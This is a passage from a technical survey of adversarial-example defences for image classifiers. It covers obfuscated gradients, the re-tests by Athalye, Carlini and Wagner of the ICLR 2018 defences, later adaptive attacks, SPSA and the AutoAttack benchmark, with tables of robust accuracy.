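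Their example is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns the noise's strength during adversarial training. According to the paper that proposed it, the method shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. They attacked the networks using ten-step PGD with five restarts, computing each gradient from one noise draw or averaging over 25. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255.

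| Noise | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | – |
| On weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| On weights, one strength per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| On layer outputs, one strength per layer | 82.08% | 67.32% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add between 4 and 12 percentage points of robust accuracy. With EOT, all the noisy networks do worse than the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal under PGD at ε = 2/255 and with a vision transformer on all 1,000 classes, where they averaged only five draws. The noise may also have weakened the attacks used in training, which would explain why these networks ended up less robust.

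The table also suggests that the checklist missed the problem because its five signs compare attacks with one another, so they can't reveal an obstacle that weakens every attack about equally. In the second row, noise raises accuracy by 9.5 points under FGSM and 9.7 under PGD, so PGD remains the stronger attack, as expected.

Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the claim that the defence passes all five tests. They repeated only the comparison between FGSM and PGD, and they used different networks, which leaves a small gap in the counterexample. They recommended adding attacks with EOT to the checklist, but warned that it might still miss some cases.

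### Clearing a defence with the signs

Later papers have used the signs in different ways, and some have added their own checks. *DRIFT* (2025) tests the gradient directly on a defence that includes randomness. It moves ImageNet images a short way in random directions and compares the actual change in the loss with the change predicted by the gradient, computed with EOT and identity BPDA. The gradients had a median length of 1.67, so they had neither vanished nor exploded, and the mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. If these are absolute differences, they are not small, because a gradient of length 1.67 in a 224 × 224 colour image gives a typical slope of only about 0.004 in a random direction. The longest move had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, whereas changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of about 6. A gradient can be accurate over such a short distance and still mislead an attack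 that uses the whole budget.

A reversed order can also be a false alarm. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked a network that locates objects in photographs and whose units communicate by on-off pulses. PGD with ten steps reduced its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042 and removed 29% of its detections. A stronger optimiser with 100 steps removed 89% of the detections but left a slightly higher accuracy score, 0.056. But both attacks minimised the network's total confidence in its detections, not its accuracy. The stronger attack did better at that objective, so the reversal is not good evidence of obfuscated gradients. Kang and Baek also argue that the gradients must be informative because attacks transferred from other networks had little effect. That is weaker evidence, since those attacks may have suited the other networks better. Kang and Baek left query-based attacks for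 future work.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) rely on the signs more heavily in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. Their module, A3, uses a learned mask to scale down some of a network's internal activity. To rule out obfuscated gradients, they showed that accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps and as the budget grows to 64/255, and that white-box attacks are stronger than a black-box one. They did not include random search in their checks.

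The results show why this isn't enough. AutoAttack, in the last column, combines three white-box attacks with one black-box attack. All three rows are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 49.12% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off | 51.56% | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66% | 57.01% | 47.28% |

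A3 improves accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Most of the 3.0-point gain remains when the module is off, so it comes from training. Switching the module on at test time adds 8.1 points against 100-step PGD but 0.6 against AutoAttack, so it mainly makes PGD less effective.

The mask may be part of the reason. Gonçalves and colleagues made it differentiable to avoid obfuscated gradients, but it is a sigmoid made ten times steeper, so its derivative is close to zero over most of its range. The same is true of the saturated sigmoid in Biggio and colleagues' PDF classifiers. The mask's formula also includes random noise, and Gonçalves and colleagues report no attack with EOT. A more direct test would keep the module on the forward pass and replace it with the identity on the backward pass.

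## The nine ICLR 2018 defences re-tested

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, to find out how common obfuscated gradients were in published work. In a talk on their paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they counted 13 accepted defence papers. They tested all nine that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of these and to 55% for the seventh, Defense-GAN.

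### Which papers, and under whose rules

Because the study included every paper that met its criteria, seven out of nine is a fair measure of how often obfuscated gradients got past reviewers at ICLR 2018. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains why three of the four excluded papers were left out. Two had proofs of robustness, which no attack can overturn if the proofs are correct and their assumptions hold. The third, on ensemble adversarial training by Tramèr and colleagues, claimed robustness only to black-box attacks.

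Athalye, Carlini and Wagner kept each attack within the threat model set out in the defence's own paper. They used the datasets on which the papers claimed robustness, but where a paper used both MNIST and a harder dataset, they attacked only the harder one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet they attacked 1,000 random images, with a random target label for each. They reported only one successful attack per defence, because one is enough to refute a robustness claim. A better attack might lower some of the accuracies further.

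In the table, ℓ∞ budgets are on the 0–1 pixel scale, where 0.031 is about 8/255 and 0.015 about 4/255. Most of the claimed figures come from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who quote them from the defence papers. The ones for activation pruning and PGD training come from robust-ml, a website that lists open-source defences and later analyses of them.

| Defence | Images | Budget | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Technique |
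|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1% of the image's length | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | Not offered as a defence | 2% | High-confidence examples |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 51% | 9%, on a flawed copy | EOT |
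| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | ℓ2, about 4.0 | 70% to over 95% | 55% | BPDA |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 46% | 47% | No stronger attack found |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.015 | About 15% | About 15% | No stronger attack found |

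### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, wanted to break the linear response that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding replaces each value with a row of binary digits. With l levels, digit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

The code works much like the rounding preprocessor in the previous section. A budget of 0.031 can raise 0.66 only to 0.691, which has the same code. It can raise 0.68 to 0.711, which changes the seventh digit of the code from 0 to 1. Between such changes, the code's derivative with respect to the pixel is zero. Buckman and colleagues therefore tested the defence with their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over the binary codes. An encoded network kept 50% accuracy under this attack. Adversarial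 training with seven steps of LS-PGA raised that to 79.16%, which Buckman and colleagues reported as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack, up from 50.00%.

The defence paper's own results contained one of the five warning signs, because an attack made without using the encoding did more damage than one designed for it. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network cut the encoded network's accuracy to 67%.

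For BPDA, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each digit's jump with a ramp, x − k/l, clipped to between 0 and 1. For a pixel of 0.66, the third digit becomes 0.36 on the backward pass and has a slope of 1. Rounding the ramp up gives the true digit. The paper's formula rounds down, which must be a mistake, since that would turn almost every digit into 0. With this ramp, the attack reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, about the same as an undefended network's.

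In the re-test, the adversarially trained version still had 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, the attack used in the original test, but only 30% under BPDA, well below the 47% that PGD training achieves without any encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to withstand only weak adversarial examples, much as FGSM training produces networks that withstand only FGSM.

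### Five image transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried to remove perturbations before the image reached the classifier. Three of their methods were simple baselines:

- cropping and rescaling the image;
- storing each pixel with fewer bits;
- compressing the image as a JPEG.

"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" recommends two of its more elaborate transformations, total variance minimisation and image quilting. Total variance minimisation drops pixels at random and fills the gaps smoothly. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images, cut so that their edges match.

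The best of these kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest attack tried, with a perturbation length of 1% of the image's length. robust-ml lists a stronger claim of 70% accuracy at 6%. Guo and colleagues had no success with white-box attacks, and considered it very important that the attacker could not know the random choices made at test time.

An attacker needs to know only how the defence makes those choices, not their outcomes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT against cropping, and BPDA with the identity against bit reduction and JPEG compression. They combined EOT and BPDA against the two recommended methods, which are random and non-differentiable. Every targeted attack succeeded, and accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest transformation at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered.

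They broke each transformation separately, so a combination might still hold. In the talk they acknowledged this but said that combining weak defences usually achieves little unless there is an argument that each covers another's weakness. They cited a 2017 study by He and others, which found that combinations were not much stronger than their strongest single defence. Their answer is plausible for these transformations but untested, since they reported no attack on a combination of them.

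### A detector that its authors did not call a defence

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, wanted to describe the regions in which adversarial examples lie. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data seem to fill around a point. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from an input to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images, then

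LID = −1 / average of ln(rᵢ/r_k)

Three neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an LID of 3.3. Distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give an LID of 19, because neighbours in a space with many dimensions tend to be at nearly equal distances. Ma and colleagues measured the distances between a network's internal activations in each layer. Adversarial examples had higher LID than ordinary images, and a simple classifier trained on these values could distinguish them.

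To test whether an attacker could evade this classifier, they added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which then had a success rate of 0%. That attack sets no limit on the perturbation, so the failure means that the search got stuck because its gradient ignores changes in the neighbours.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left out the penalty and attacked the classifier as if no detector existed, but they required high confidence in the wrong label, which κ controls in the Carlini–Wagner attack. At a perturbation budget of 0.015, this cut accuracy to 2%, and the detector classified 97% of the adversarial examples as normal, compared with 98% of ordinary images. (Their summary of results instead gives 5% accuracy at 0.031.) Ma and colleagues had trained and tested the detector on Carlini–Wagner examples with κ = 0, which stop just past the decision boundary. Examples further inside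 the wrong class probably have more ordinary neighbours. High LID may therefore be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a general property of adversarial examples, which matters for the original paper's scientific claim as well as for LID's use as a detector.

### Random units and random sizes

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off some units in each layer whenever the network runs (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018, *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*). The probability of switching off a unit depends on the size of its output, and the network scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. robust-ml lists a claimed accuracy of 51% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255.

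Dhillon and colleagues had tested SAP with a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner instead used EOT, summing the gradients of ten draws at every step of an iterated attack. They also had to fix a numerical fault that made the gradients explode when the backward pass divided by numbers close to zero. They reported 9% accuracy at 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten runs, accuracy at 0.031 stayed below 10%.

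These figures came from a flawed re-implementation that made SAP weaker than it should be. Dhillon, SAP's first author, and Carlini, one of the attackers, corrected them in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The 2018 attack does not work on a correct version of SAP, but a new attack using BPDA reduces its accuracy to 0.1%, so the defence is still broken.

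The other randomised defence changes the image instead of the network. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at random on a black 331 × 331 background, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The method needs no retraining and can go in front of any network. Xie and colleagues report second place in the 2017 defence contest on the page for their entry, *NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, which put the random layer in front of a network from ensemble adversarial training. Attackers in that contest had no access to the weights, so the result is not evidence of white-box robustness.

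Xie and colleagues tested their defence against three white-box attacks, which targeted the bare classifier, one fixed pattern of resizing and padding, and a small fixed set of patterns. The last reduced accuracy the most, leaving Inception v3 with 32.8% on images it had originally classified correctly. robust-ml lists a claim of 86%, presumably for the defence combined with a more robust network. Xie and colleagues considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible, and doubted that it would converge.

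EOT avoids the heavy computation of attacking all 12,528 patterns at every step by drawing a few new ones each time and relying on the average over many steps. The perturbation optimised on the fixed set had overfitted its few patterns, as a network can overfit a small training set. With fresh draws, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reached the target label for every image and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. They again counted an image as misclassified only if all ten answers were wrong. Their perturbation budget of 0.031 was below the 10/255 (about 0.039) that robust-ml gives for the original claim.

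### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Both purification defences in the group use a generative model to move an input back towards realistic images. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2018) argued that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions of the training distribution. Their generative model, a PixelCNN, estimates the probability of each pixel value from the values before it. PixelDefend goes through the image in order and replaces each pixel value with the most probable one within ε of it, which approximates finding the most probable nearby image.

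An attack through the whole procedure would have to backpropagate through a sequence of PixelCNN evaluations. Song and colleagues considered this impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. With an ordinary ResNet as the classifier, they reported 46% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. In their abstract, they claim a higher figure, an increase in accuracy from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, which probably refers to PixelDefend in front of a more robust classifier.

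PixelDefend changes each pixel value by at most ε, so its output stays close to its input and BPDA can approximate it with the identity function. With this attack, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to 9%. They attacked a version that used PixelCNN++, a newer form of the published system's generative model, because a trained copy was available. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

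Like the generative purifier in the previous section, Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, searches for the numbers z whose generated image G(z) is closest to the input, and classifies G(z) instead. The generator G comes from a generative adversarial network, and the search uses gradient descent. Defense-GAN's designers attacked it by backpropagating through the entire search. Although the attack set no limit on the perturbation, it fooled the most vulnerable version on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%, which suggests that the attack failed because its gradients were poor.

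Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked Defense-GAN in two ways. The first tests the idea behind the defence, that images the generator can produce are safe to classify. They used the reparameterised attack from the previous section, which searches over z directly, and found an adversarial example for every digit, running 50,000 steps per digit in under a minute. The average perturbation had an ℓ2 length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an unprotected classifier. Adversarial examples therefore exist among the generator's own images, and even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass them to the classifier unchanged.

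But the real system's search is imperfect and often turns these images into harmless ones, so the second attack used BPDA on the actual defence. It succeeded on 45% of digits, with perturbations of up to about 4.0, leaving accuracy at 55%.

The remaining 55% is hard to credit to the principle of the defence. Errors in the search stop the first attack, and improving the search would bring the system closer to the ideal version, which fails on every digit. The BPDA attack may also be far from the best possible, because the reconstructed digit can differ from the input much more than PixelDefend's output does, which makes the identity a rougher approximation. Still, nobody in the study got the real system below 55%, and in the talk Athalye and Carlini named it as a target for others to try. The evidence covers only MNIST, since the designers never showed that the method works on CIFAR-10.

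### The two defences that stood

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not substantially lower the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. They measured 47% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031, against a claim of 46%. PGD training adds no component between the image and the loss that could obstruct an attack. It also trains against the kind of strong attack a white-box attacker would use, so a network could lower its training loss through misleading gradients only if they misled PGD too. This can happen, and the evidence that it did not happen here is that the original evaluation showed none of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

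Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also noted that researchers had found adversarial training hard to scale to ImageNet, and that a network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations gains little robustness in other norms.

Cascade adversarial training, by Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, survived the re-test, but that does not make it a good defence. Its claim held up because it was modest and had been measured properly. The method trains one network, makes adversarial examples on it with an iterated attack, and adds these to the training data of a second network, whose other adversarial examples are all one-step. A further term in the loss keeps the logits for a clean image and its adversarial version close together. The designers tested the method with the Carlini–Wagner attack and reported about 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%.

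### What the defenders answered

Athalye and Carlini said in the talk that they had shown their results to the defences' authors. The acknowledgements in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* thank researchers behind five of the seven broken defences for discussing their papers, but no one from the SAP or Defense-GAN teams.

The paper records two of the replies. Ma and colleagues stressed that they had not intended LID as a defence. This is fair, and the paper acknowledges it, but they had also presented the detector as hard to evade, citing an attack that failed for reasons other than the detector's robustness. Guo and colleagues, who proposed the input transformations, replied that their defence might do better against an attacker who does not know exactly how the quilting works. A defender could, for instance, keep the collection of patches secret. Claiming robustness only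 under such secrecy would be a new and weaker claim, and it would need its own test with an attacker who can submit images and study the outputs.

The SAP erratum is the fullest reply, and it also shows how a re-test can go wrong. According to the talk, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner checked their implementation of each defence by first reproducing the paper's original result under the original weak attack. This check missed the flaw in their implementation of SAP. Only four of the nine papers had complete source code available at the time, and SAP was not among them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had made their own code public and told the audience that they might have made mistakes.

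### How much the study proves

The study refutes seven sets of results, counting the detector, using adversarial examples that anyone can check, but it does not prove that defences in general must fail. One of the nine was robust to a stated attack, and three of the other accepted papers were not tested because they made a different kind of claim. A successful attack is also weak evidence about whether the idea behind a defence could help in another form. Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse and PixelDefend left it unchanged, but Athalye and Carlini said in the talk that they had usually not tried the other defences with adversarial training.

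The defences failed even though their designers had put serious work into testing them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner estimate that evaluation made up about half of a typical defence paper. In three of the seven cases, the designers' own results contained an anomaly. Adversarial examples transferred from another model beat those made directly against thermometer encoding, and attacks with no limit on distortion failed against LID and Defense-GAN. In two more cases, random resizing and PixelDefend, the designers had considered the right kind of attack but dismissed it as needing too much computation or being too hard to optimise. They had shown that one way of computing the gradient was impractical, but an attacker can use another.

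### The recommendations

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew their advice from these failures. Labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" mean different things in different papers, so they ask designers to list what the attacker knows:

- the architecture and the weights;
- the training algorithm and the training data;
- for a randomised defence, the values drawn or only their distribution;
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can submit inputs, and whether the reply contains logits or only a label.

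A defender may keep some of this secret, but in their view a convincing threat model should at least reveal the architecture and the training algorithm and let the attacker submit inputs. It should also place no artificial limit on computation, such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps, because new methods can reduce the computation an attack needs. Xie and colleagues had argued that attacking many patterns would take too much computation, but a new method removed that obstacle within months. In a second talk, Athalye and Carlini suggested running more than 100 steps of gradient descent, and perhaps more than 1,000.

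*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends making claims specific enough to be disproved. Its example is a claim of 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. To test such a claim, others need every setting of the defence, and ideally its source code and a trained copy. The error over SAP is a good argument for releasing code, because the attackers would not have had to rebuild the defence themselves.

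The last recommendation is to test the final version of the defence with an adaptive attack. If the designers change the defence in response to the results, they have to adapt the attack again, just as they would need new test data after tuning a model on the old test set. An existing attack held back until the end is not a substitute, because it was not designed to defeat this defence.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also want designers to combine attacks image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 60 of 100 images, with 30 images in common. Each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, so a paper that reports only the best single attack would give that figure. Together the attacks fool the network on 90 images, so an attacker who can try both leaves 10% accuracy.

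Designers of other defences were already starting to test them with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks* (Tramèr, Carlini et al., 2020) puts the share of defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017 and, citing the ICLR study, at one third in 2018. By 2020, nearly all defences were tested this way.

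## Thirteen later defences and the AutoAttack standard

Designers tested their defences more rigorously after 2018, but many published robustness figures were still far too high. The tools for a proper test mostly existed by then, but people used them incorrectly. To fix this, some researchers wanted a new attack for every defence, while others wanted one strong automatic test that needs no tuning.

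### Attacking without a gradient

While Athalye, Carlini and Wagner were re-testing the ICLR defences, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions by a different method. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as

obscurity = average loss under the worst perturbations within the budget − average loss under this attack

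Researchers testing a defence can measure only the second term. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest asking in advance whether a test would find adversarial examples if they existed. A transferred attack would often miss them, because the substitute model can have different weaknesses from the defended one.

Their own test, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone. Let f be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit:

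1. Draw a random vector v whose entries are all 1 or −1.
2. Compute f at x + cv and at x − cv, where c is a small fixed distance.
3. Estimate the gradient as v·(f(x + cv) − f(x − cv)) / 2c.
4. Average the estimates from many draws, take a step that lowers f, and move the result back inside the budget if necessary.

SPSA works on the toy classifier behind the rounding preprocessor, where backpropagation returns zero. With c = 0.06, rounding turns every change into 0.1, and the estimates average 1.67 times the true weights, so every entry has the right sign. With c = 0.04, rounding undoes every change and the estimate is zero. SPSA therefore helps only if c is large enough to move the input out of the flat region.

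SPSA cut the accuracy of an ImageNet network behind JPEG compression from 15% to 0% at a budget of 2/255. It cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% under a transferred attack to about 10%. The winner of the 2017 defence competition used a neural network to clean each image. It kept 75% accuracy in what its designers called a white-box test, but that test used only adversarial examples transferred from the undefended classifier. Because the cleaning network is differentiable, Uesato and colleagues didn't need SPSA. They ran PGD through the whole system and reduced accuracy to 0%.

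SPSA reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 51%, while PGD reduced it to 47%. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, which is some evidence that the network's gradients were informative. Other designers adopted the same check. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported a network with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. Such a result makes gradient masking less likely but does not rule it out.

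### A checklist with a warning attached

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist. Besides the warning signs from the ICLR study, it includes several practical tests:

- Double the number of attack steps and confirm that the success rate does not rise.
- Compare attacks image by image, since a gradient-free attack should almost never succeed where a gradient attack fails.
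- Remove parts of the defence and confirm that the attack works on what remains.
- Try any new attack on a defence that others have already broken.

Carlini and colleagues warned against following the list mechanically. They thought some useless defences would probably pass every item, and noted that PGD training, one of the strongest defences, does not satisfy all of them. Gradient-free attacks work badly on randomised models.

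### Thirteen defences, each with its own attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each defence had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported results for every defence they initially selected. Because they chose for variety, the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the field, whereas the earlier seven out of nine was a failure rate for ICLR 2018.

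Nearly all the designers had tried some form of adaptive attack, and all had released their code or supplied it on request. Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the robustness of every defence. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of several defences, at a budget of about 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

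| Defence | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble, budget 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, used as a classifier | 55% | 37% |

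Several defences kept some robustness, though usually no more than they would have had without the proposed technique. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images, ended with robust accuracy close to the 42.5% of its underlying network. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its adversarially trained version ended with lower robust accuracy than the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone, which is at least 40%.

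Existing attacks were enough to break the diverse ensemble. Its designers had tested it with many attacks, but several were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps. Tripling PGD's step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three repetitions lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. This attack eventually lowered accuracy to 0%.

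### k-winners-take-all

In this defence, each layer passes on its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k = 1 and a layer with two units computes (3.0, 2.9). It passes on (3.0, 0). If a tiny change to the image turns these values into (3.0, 3.1), the layer passes on (0, 3.1), and the rest of the network receives a very different input. The gradient at the original image is correct while the first output is larger, but it contains no information about the switch. The designers intended this to make gradients useless to an attacker.

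They tested the defence with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network. They called this transfer the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally when their training starts from different random weights.

Running PGD for 400 steps did not solve the problem. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near an image, it was roughly flat over very short distances and then jumped. They therefore estimated an average gradient over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations per step with a standard deviation of 8/255. Their text describes finite differences, as in SPSA, but their printed formula averages backpropagated gradients. After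 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Like the adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding, this one had learned to withstand only the weak attack used in its training.

### A detector that survived EOT

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposed a detector based on the idea that random noise affects adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Let m(x) be the predicted class's logit minus the logit of some other class. The detector adds noise many times and computes

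drop = m(x) − average of m(x + noise)

It rejects the image if the drop is too large for any of the other classes. Suppose the limit is 3. An ordinary image might have a lead of 10 that shrinks to 9 under noise, a drop of 1. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, so its lead might be 0.1 and fall to −5, a drop of 5.1. PGD makes the lead as large as possible, perhaps 40, and if noise cuts this to 30, the drop is 10. The detector would catch both adversarial examples, the first because it is too close to the boundary and the second because it is too far past it.

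The designers had also combined PGD with EOT, which averages the gradient over the noise. Although this made the gradient more accurate, the attack was still optimizing the wrong objective. The resulting adversarial examples kept their wrong label under noise, but PGD gave that label an abnormally large lead over the others, so the detector caught most of them.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They took an ordinary image x_t from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image produce the same logits:

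minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖₂²

An input whose logits match those of an ordinary image also has an ordinary lead. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged 17% of the adversarial examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. Adding EOT to the new objective reduced detection to 0%, below the rate of false alarms on ordinary images. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that matching logits is much harder on an adversarially trained classifier, and they left open whether the detector would work better with such a classifier.

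BPDA can fail in the same way. The ME-Net paper used it to approximate gradients through the non-differentiable reconstruction step but did not average over the random pixel masks. Adding EOT, which does this averaging, explains the drop from 35% to 15% in the table.

Another defence was a detector that rejected an image if noise changed the prediction much, or if an attack needed too many steps to change the label. Its designers tested it with an attack that combined four loss terms, two of which required BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues avoided BPDA by creating a high-confidence adversarial example and searching the line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, with no detections. They concluded that BPDA suits functions that are already almost differentiable and does not make an arbitrary loss usable.

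### AutoAttack, part by part

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) drew nearly the opposite lesson from similar failures. They found poor evaluations even in papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines, and blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings.

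**APGD with cross-entropy.** Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, so a tester has to find a good value for each network. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε and reduces them when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either condition holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
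- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best point found so far. In the two-value example from the section on PGD, steps of 0.1 from the origin alternated between two points forever. Only half of those steps raised the loss, so APGD would shorten them, but it would still need a random start to escape the symmetry. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them.

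**APGD with a ratio of logits.** A better step size doesn't help if cross-entropy's gradient is zero, as it was for distilled networks with very large logits. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, give a DLR loss of −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Logits of 200, 100 and 0 also give −0.5, because multiplying every logit by the same positive constant doesn't change the loss, whereas the Carlini–Wagner loss would change from −1 to −100. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving no gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

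The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) builds on DeepFool's flat approximation of the decision boundary. DeepFool moves from its current point to the nearest point on that flat boundary. FAB also finds the boundary point nearest to the original image and moves to a weighted average of the two, which keeps the total perturbation smaller. Whenever the label changes, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues. Scaling the logits doesn't affect the attack, because the estimated distance is a logit gap divided by the length of its gradient, and both grow by the same factor.

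*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the model's output scores and computes no gradients, so misleading gradients can't stop it. At each step, it changes a square patch at a random position and keeps the change if the loss moves in the attacker's favour. The perturbation stays close to the edge of the budget throughout. AutoAttack runs it with up to 5,000 queries per image.

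AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Network | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
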